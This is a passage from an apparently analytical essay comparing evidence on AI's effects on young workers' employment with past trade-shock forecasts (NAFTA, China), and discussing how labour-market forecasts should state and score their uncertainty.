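A 19 percent gap among young workers is compatible with a small national effect. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the more exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the entire gap and created no jobs elsewhere, the shortfall would be at most about 1.2 percent of the sample's employment (0.1 × 0.57 × 0.21).

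The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations have not been leaving or losing their jobs at a higher rate than others. Factories that competed with China also shrank partly by hiring fewer young people. Layoff counts do not include people who were never hired, such as someone who never gets a first job in accounting.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They checked several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, using firms with records going back to 2018:

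| What the comparison accounts for | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Working from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (not statistically significant) |

Education is the hardest of these to interpret. If the pandemic harmed students' learning, employers may be hiring fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller estimate is better. But AI is especially good at the written, formal knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. The researchers also found a split by AI exposure among occupations with few college graduates, so education can't explain everything.

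The exposed occupations had an unusual rise and fall before ChatGPT. They gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, then lost that gain by late 2022. If the later decline were only a return to normal after the pandemic, it should have stopped once the gain was gone. It continued for more than three years, which makes this explanation less convincing, though others remain possible.

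A larger problem is that a national survey shows a much smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024, the payroll records show a gap of 13.2 percent between the most and least exposed groups. The American Community Survey shows 2.2 percent, with a range from a loss of 5.5 percent to a gain of 1.1 percent. ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. The 19 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for all young Americans in exposed jobs, although later national data may show a larger gap than the survey did in 2024.

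Other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated automation from assistance, using records of how people use Claude. Among young workers, employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The timing of interest rate changes or the pandemic does not obviously explain that pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI is involved.

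### Denmark and the difference between exposure and use

The Danish survey shows which employers use AI, which exposure scores don't. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey responses to government records of earnings and hours through December 2024. They compared workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with similar ones that did not, before and after chatbots arrived.

They found no effect on average earnings or hours and could rule out changes larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for workplaces that had invested in them. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some moved into better-paid occupations, where their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few did so to affect the average.

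Employment of young Danes in exposed occupations had declined, as in the ADP data. But employment of young workers had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is strong evidence that adopting chatbots did not directly cause the early Danish decline, and it raises doubts about how much of the early American gap was due to AI.

The Danish study is less useful for judging more recent developments because its data end before the American gap widened from 15 to 19 percent, and AI systems have since become much more capable of carrying out whole tasks. It could also miss effects on employers that do not use chatbots. If such a company stops hiring junior staff because it expects AI to replace them soon, or because a competitor that uses AI has taken its customers, the study would count the company as unaffected.

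### Unemployment and total employment

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for changes in the mix of occupations across the whole workforce. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should fall. Its researchers, writing for Brookings in 2025, found a broadly stable labor market 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This method doesn't rely on one company's payroll clients, but it can't detect a hiring slowdown that has not yet changed the mix of jobs much. The result also predates the most recent year of AI progress.

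In a March 2026 study, Anthropic compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30 percent with no measured exposure. Its exposure measure combines the theoretical task ratings with actual use of Claude, giving full weight to automation and half weight to assistance. The unemployment gap between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. However, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14 percent, though this result was only just statistically significant.

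Anthropic estimated that it could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the unemployment gap. A white-collar recession that doubled unemployment among exposed workers from 3 to 6 percent would be easy to see. But the exposed workers are a quarter of the American workforce, or more than 40 million people, so AI could have put roughly 400,000 of them out of work without producing a clear result.

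Studies of new graduates seem to conflict. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment initially fell by 5 percentage points among graduates from the most AI-exposed majors, and that their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant increase in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

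Both findings can be correct. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop is employed, so unemployment can stay low even when graduates lose a lot of pay. Fairlie and Wu also studied graduates as a group, while the Census Bureau paper concentrated on the most exposed majors. The effect on pay may not be limited to graduates. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found slower real wage growth in occupations that used AI more, but no detectable effect on employment.

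A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US compares white-collar employment with its own past trend, rather than comparing exposed workers with others. It finds 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would be if the 2005–2019 trend had continued, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that employers are hiring fewer people, not laying more off.

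The number of missing jobs depends on whether the old trend would have continued without AI. The researchers note that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have caused part of the shortfall. Scott's trend-based forecast of Chinese trade could not separate the causes either.

Most of the other studies compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones, so they estimate relative effects, not national totals. This is a greater limitation for AI than it was for trade. Most American workers faced no import competition and could serve as a reasonable comparison group. If AI reduces hiring in nearly every occupation, it also harms the comparison group, and the estimated effect shrinks even as total losses grow. Anthropic acknowledges that it would not attribute a rise in unemployment to AI if the rise were similar for all workers.

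### Which lessons carry over

Some lessons from trade should apply to AI because they depend on how employers and displaced workers behave. Others depend on features of the China shock that AI may not share.

| Lesson from trade | What it depended on | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| National averages can hide heavy losses | A small group bearing most of the cost | Yes, though the group may be an age group or occupation instead of a town |
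| Employers shrink partly by hiring fewer young people | Firms avoiding layoffs where they can | Probably; hiring has slowed more than layoffs have risen |
| New jobs often go to other people | Displaced workers lacking the skills or location for new jobs | Probably, but no study has followed enough displaced workers for long enough |
| Exposed towns can stay depressed for decades | Concentrated losses and few educated residents | Less likely for most places, but possible where one exposed employer dominates |
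| Well-paid workers recover | Plenty of skilled jobs outside the affected industries | Uncertain, because AI may affect those jobs too |
| Total national losses are small or disputed | Most of the economy being free of import competition | Uncertain, because far more jobs are exposed |

The last two rows show the most reassuring results in the trade record, but those results depended on the availability of unexposed jobs, just as the decline of factory towns depended on concentrated losses. EIG is right that the worst local damage from China may not recur, but the recovery of well-paid workers may not recur either. The best early test would be to follow experienced office workers who lose their jobs and see how long they search, what kind of work they find and how much it pays.

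## How much uncertainty the forecasts should state

Nobody yet knows how displaced office workers will fare, so a forecast of AI job losses should include an estimate of how far off it could be. Trade forecasters rarely gave one. Some AI forecasters now do, but even a careful range usually covers only the assumptions the forecaster thought to vary.

### Doubt about numbers and doubt about models

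Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers put into a model. Shikher's model of NAFTA, for example, predicted trade changes about a quarter as large when he lowered the elasticity. A modeler can measure this uncertainty by running the model many times with different values.

Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model contains the mechanisms that matter. If a model fixes total employment, a thousand runs with different elasticities will all show no change in the number of people with jobs, and a reader could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the forecast is reliable.

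Scenarios without probabilities measure neither kind of doubt. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios help a government prepare for each case, but a reader can't tell whether the worst, with unemployment of 11.9 percent in 2030, has a one-in-three or a one-in-a-hundred chance.

### What the trade studies stated

NAFTA modelers mostly published a single number for each outcome, sometimes with a few alternative runs. Roland-Holst and co-authors gave two figures for the gain in US GDP, based on different assumptions about competition between firms. The official study of China's WTO entry reported results with and without growth effects.

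Arnold compared the estimates across studies and called them very rough. In the studies that included investment, the estimated gain in Mexican GDP from NAFTA ranged from 3.09 to 12.68 percent. This fourfold range shows how much the modelers disagreed but doesn't capture errors they shared. All of those studies left out faster productivity growth, which Arnold considered one of NAFTA's two most important likely effects.

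Arnold also thought that running a model under many assumptions was useful for economists but of little use to nonspecialists, who lacked the time and training to interpret the results. That concern was reasonable for pages of simulations, but a member of Congress needed no training to understand a warning that job losses could be ten times as large as the estimate.

The table compares the published ranges with later evidence, using the tests applied earlier to the trade forecasts. National totals for output and jobs are in separate rows.

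| Test | Published range | Later evidence | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the shock, NAFTA | Mexican exports up 11 to 51% relative to GDP | Up 120% from all causes | No, as a prediction |
| Size of the shock, China | US imports up 5.2 to 6.9% from tariff cuts | Up more than 200% from all causes | No, as a prediction |
| Pattern across industries | NAFTA: from 5,900 apparel jobs lost to 3,500 gained | Industry trade forecasts mostly had little relation to outcomes | Too wide to show even the direction |
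| Outcomes by place | None for counties | Employment 4 to 7% lower in the counties most exposed to NAFTA | No range to test |
| Duration | None from static models | Employment rates still lower in 2019 in places exposed to China | No range to test |
| National output, NAFTA | US GDP unchanged or up by as much as 0.3% in most models | Gain of zero to 0.2% | Yes |
| National jobs, China | No change by assumption, or up to 817,000 lost | From a net gain to 2.4 million lost | Unsettled |

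The NAFTA trade forecasts may have been too high as estimates of the agreement's effect alone. Arnold later estimated that NAFTA had raised US imports from Mexico by only 7.7 percent, which is below even the lowest forecast in the first row. The range was still too low for a factory owner who wanted to know how much competition was coming, whatever its cause.

### Single figures, cutoffs and ranges for AI

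Many estimates of AI job losses still give a single number. *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, a report by the consulting firm Forrester, forecasts that AI and automation will eliminate 6 percent of US jobs, or 10.4 million, by 2030.

EIG's estimates of the share of workers exposed to AI range from less than 1 percent to 27 percent, depending on the cutoff used for how many of a worker's tasks AI could do. They are not low and high forecasts of job losses, and attaching probabilities to them would not turn them into forecasts.

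Goldman Sachs published a range for displacement, 3 to 14 percent of workers, and its later estimate of up to 9 percent fell inside it. The agreement is modestly reassuring, but the two estimates share a method, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

### Asking economists for probabilities

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues, many of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that asked people for probabilities. The researchers invited 4,866 experts between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

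In one question, respondents forecast the US unemployment rate at the start of 2030 and the start of 2050. They gave a middle estimate, a low figure with a one-in-ten chance of the rate being below it, and a high figure with a one-in-ten chance of the rate being above it. They then answered again, assuming that by the end of 2030 AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows each group's median answers for 2030, in percent.

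| Group | Overall: low, middle, high | With rapid AI progress: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.0, 5.0, 7.8 | 3.5, 6.0, 9.9 |
| AI experts | 3.1, 4.8, 8.3 | 3.9, 7.0, 10.8 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5, 4.6, 8.7 | 3.5, 6.0, 11.0 |
| General public | 3.1, 4.3, 6.5 | 3.5, 5.4, 8.7 |

Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance on average. Even if it happened, the typical economist saw only about a one-in-ten chance that unemployment would reach 10 percent, the bottom of the range Amodei warned about.

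The forecasts for labor force participation are more worrying than those for unemployment, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expected 55.0 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6 percent in 2025, with a low figure of 45.5 percent. The same group expected unemployment of only 6.0 percent. Economists expected people to leave the labor force rather than remain unemployed, much as people did in places exposed to Chinese imports.

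These medians are less precise than they look. About 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists. When Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone invited, the median participation forecast for 2050 with rapid progress fell from 58 to 55 percent, a difference of about 8 million people at today's population.

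### Agreement is not certainty

Half of the economists' middle estimates for unemployment in 2030 fell between 4.3 and 5.6 percent. The typical economist gave an 80 percent chance that unemployment would be between 3.0 and 7.8 percent. The second range is still about twice as wide after a rough adjustment for the first covering only half of the estimates. A range made from experts' best guesses can therefore understate how unsure each expert is, and the ranges across NAFTA models had the same weakness.

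Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported a panel's forecasts of unemployment in mid-2027. The average was about 4.4 percent, with the most optimistic quarter of the panel near 4 percent and the most pessimistic near 4.7. Hiring Lab called this a tight band for a one-year forecast. The panelists could agree this closely without each being confident of coming within a few tenths of a point.

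Karger and colleagues also examined how much of the economists' uncertainty came from not knowing how capable AI would become. They used the rule

*total variance = average variance within each AI scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages*

Uncertainty about how capable AI will be made up 3.7 percent of the total uncertainty in economists' forecasts of unemployment in 2030. Economists' own uncertainty within a given scenario accounted for 81 percent, and disagreement between them about the effects of the same scenario for another 15 percent. On these figures, learning how capable AI will be would remove little of the uncertainty about jobs, because forecasters would still need to know how employers and workers would respond.

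This result depends heavily on the economists' expectation that rapid progress would make only a small difference to unemployment. Suppose rapid progress has a 14 percent chance, and unemployment averages 6 percent with it and 5 percent without it. The variance between the two averages is then 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or about 0.12, compared with a total variance of about 6.4 in the survey. If unemployment instead averaged 12 percent with rapid progress, the variance between the averages would be about 5.9. An economist who misjudges the difference between the averages therefore also misjudges how much AI capability matters.

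Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different AI systems under the same scenario label. The scenarios also describe AI at the end of 2030, while the unemployment question is about the beginning of that year. This mismatch can't explain the whole result, because differences between scenarios accounted for only 1 percent of the variance in forecasts for 2050.

### Public forecasts for 2030 and 2035

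Metaculus, a website where volunteers make probability forecasts, continuously updates the results in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. The hub's questions come from the *Labor Automation Tournament*, which has 93 questions on employment, wages, AI adoption and education. The table shows forecasts for 2030 as of December 5, 2026. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that each outcome would be below the lower figure and a 25% chance that it would be above the upper figure.

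| Outcome in 2030 | Lower | Median | Upper | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employment, change from 2025 | −6.2% | −0.9% | +3.2% | 42 |
| Software developers, change from 2025 | −21.9% | −6.7% | +5.3% | 45 |
| Registered nurses, change from 2025 | +0.3% | +7.7% | +17.9% | 43 |
| Unemployment among new graduates | 7.1% | 9.5% | 11.7% | 39 |
| Long-term unemployment rate | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 35 |

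The uncertainty is larger for later years. The median forecast for US employment in 2035 is a fall of 2.2 percent, and the middle half of the forecast runs from a fall of 11.3 percent to a gain of 4.5 percent.

Metaculus also asks about employment if AI stops improving on benchmarks. In that case, the median for 2035 is a gain of 0.7 percent, and the middle half of the forecast is about 30 percent narrower. Forecasters are more confident about a future without much AI progress, which fits the wider ranges that economists gave for rapid progress.

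### A worked range

A simple formula can show how quickly uncertainty builds up:

*workers still without a job after a year = exposed workers × share whose employers adopt AI × share of those displaced × share of those not re-employed within a year*

The inputs below are illustrative values for a five-year period, not estimates of what will happen. The last column shows how much each input contributes to the spread of the result.

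| Illustrative input | Low | Middle | High | Share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed workers | 20 million | 30 million | 45 million | 8% |
| Employer adopts AI | 15% | 30% | 60% | 24% |
| Displaced, if the employer adopts | 5% | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| Not re-employed within a year | 20% | 30% | 45% | 8% |
| Result | 30,000 | 405,000 | 5.5 million | |

The highest result is about 180 times the lowest, but all four inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme if they are independent. Suppose each range has an 80 percent chance of containing the true value, and being too high by some factor is as likely as being too low by the same factor. The high values are 1.5, 2, 3 and 1.5 times the middle values, so the combined factor is

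*exp(√[(ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)²]) ≈ 4.1*

Dividing and multiplying the middle result by 4.1 gives an 80 percent range of about 100,000 to 1.7 million workers, a 17-fold spread.

The displacement rate adds the most uncertainty. If researchers knew it exactly, the spread would shrink from 17-fold to about sixfold. Knowing the re-employment rate exactly would reduce it only to about 15-fold. Research on what employers do with their staff after adopting AI would therefore narrow this forecast far more than another exposure score. Some uncertainty would probably remain, since even after decades of research on the China shock, EIG puts the number of jobs lost at 1 million to 2 million.

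The inputs are also unlikely to be independent. Better AI could encourage more employers to adopt it, replace more of their workers, and leave those workers with fewer jobs to move into. If all four inputs rose and fell together perfectly, the 80 percent range would be the full 30,000 to 5.5 million. A forecaster who varies each input separately will miss how these links widen the range.

These ranges don't account for mechanisms that the formula omits. If employers adopt AI, dismiss nobody and hire fewer beginners, the displacement rate is zero, so the formula gives zero whatever the other inputs are. But if employers normally hire 1.5 million newcomers a year into exposed occupations and cut that by 10 percent, 750,000 fewer newcomers are hired over five years. If 30 percent of those who miss out are still without work a year later, 225,000 people are affected, more than half the formula's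 middle result. To count them, the forecaster has to add a term for hiring. This scenario is realistic because the slowdown among young Americans in exposed occupations has come through reduced hiring.

The formula also can't produce a net gain in jobs, because none of its inputs can be negative. If cheaper services increased sales enough for firms to hire more people, the true effect would be below the entire range.

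Forecasters can address known omissions by publishing results from models with different structures and listing what each leaves out. They can't calculate the effect of a mechanism nobody has thought of, so they also have to widen the range by judgment. With inputs as uncertain as these, anyone who states less than a tenfold range for national job losses should explain what evidence makes it narrower. Goldman's range of 3 to 14 percent is less than fivefold because it relies on past technologies, so the bank should say that the range holds only if AI displaces workers much as those technologies did.

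### Are two trade episodes enough?

The well-known forecasting failures on NAFTA and China's WTO entry can't show how often economic forecasts fail. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers study them partly because the outcomes surprised economists. Researchers have less reason to return to a forecast that worked.

The trade errors don't show how large the errors about AI will be, or in which direction. Imports from China grew about 30 times as much as the official study predicted, but Goldman's forecast that 9 percent of workers will be displaced can't be too low by that factor, because 30 times 9 percent is more than the whole workforce. Frey and Osborne's 47 percent has so far looked too high rather than too low.

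Evidence from other agreements weakens the small-sample objection. Kehoe and colleagues tested a current model on four later agreements and again found that predicted and actual trade growth by industry were, on average, uncorrelated. Policymakers had used the same kind of model to assess many of these agreements in advance. The poor results were therefore not limited to NAFTA or to outdated software.

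The eight trade flows in that test share a model and several countries, so they are not independent trials. The test also doesn't cover jobs, local losses or how long workers take to recover. Kehoe and colleagues note that the failures may be specific to trade reforms, since a similar model did well on Spain's tax reform. This is a good reason not to assume AI forecasts will fail at the same rate.

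AI forecasters can learn from the trade forecasts without knowing how often those forecasts failed. A model that holds employment constant can't predict a fall in employment, whether the cause is imports or software. The trade record is further evidence that such omissions can hide serious harm, so it is a better guide to what an AI forecast should include than to how wide its range of estimates should be.

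### Forecasts that others can check

A checkable forecast needs a date, a precise outcome and a data source. Karger and colleagues defined the unemployment rate in their survey and named the official series for scoring the forecasts. Forrester's announcement is harder to check because its headline says that AI will automate 6 percent of US jobs, while the text says AI could account for 6 percent of job losses. The figure of 10.4 million fits either reading, since it is 6 percent of about 173 million jobs and close to 6 percent of all layoffs and closures over six years at EIG's annual rate.

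The forecast should also name places and groups. On Metaculus, the median forecast for technology employment in Washington state in 2027 is 1.5 percent below the 2025 level, with a middle half from −5.2 to +1.4 percent. That is more local detail than most AI estimates offer, but a statewide figure can still hide a struggling town. To measure recovery, forecasters could estimate what share of office workers laid off in 2027 will earn at least 90 percent of their old pay by 2030. An overall employment forecast can't show this, because other people may get the new jobs.

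Forecasters need to state their conditions in advance too. When Kehoe and colleagues tested the later trade agreements, they left out Australian beef exports to the United States. A quota had stayed in place, and the price of US beef imports had more than doubled, partly because of mad cow disease. The exclusion was sensible, but forecasters should list such exceptions beforehand so that they can't add them later to excuse a miss. A conditional forecast should also come with an unconditional one, because the condition may not be met. For example, if AI keeps improving, nobody will be able to score Metaculus' forecast for a world in which it stalls.

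One miss says little about a forecaster who publishes many ranges. About 40 of 50 outcomes should fall inside 80 percent ranges, although a single recession could push many employment figures outside at once. A scoring rule can also penalize ranges that are too wide. For a figure *q* that the outcome *y* should exceed only one time in ten, a standard penalty is

*0.9 × (y − q) if y is above q, and 0.1 × (q − y) if it is below*

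The typical economist's high figure for unemployment in 2030 was 7.8 percent. If the rate turns out to be 5 percent, the penalty is 0.28, and if it is 12 percent, the penalty is 3.78. Someone who had said 15 percent to be safe would receive a penalty of 1.0 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Excessive caution is therefore penalized in ordinary times, but much less than overconfidence is in a crisis.

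Forecasters should publish reviews on a fixed schedule and keep their old forecasts, inputs and code available. An evaluator could then rerun a model with the AI capabilities and adoption rates that actually occurred, to see whether an error came from the assumptions about technology or from the model of the labor market. Reviews can start before 2030, because Karger and colleagues also asked respondents for ranges for unemployment in March 2026 and for GDP growth through the end of that year. Researchers can use those ranges as an early check on whether respondents were overconfident.
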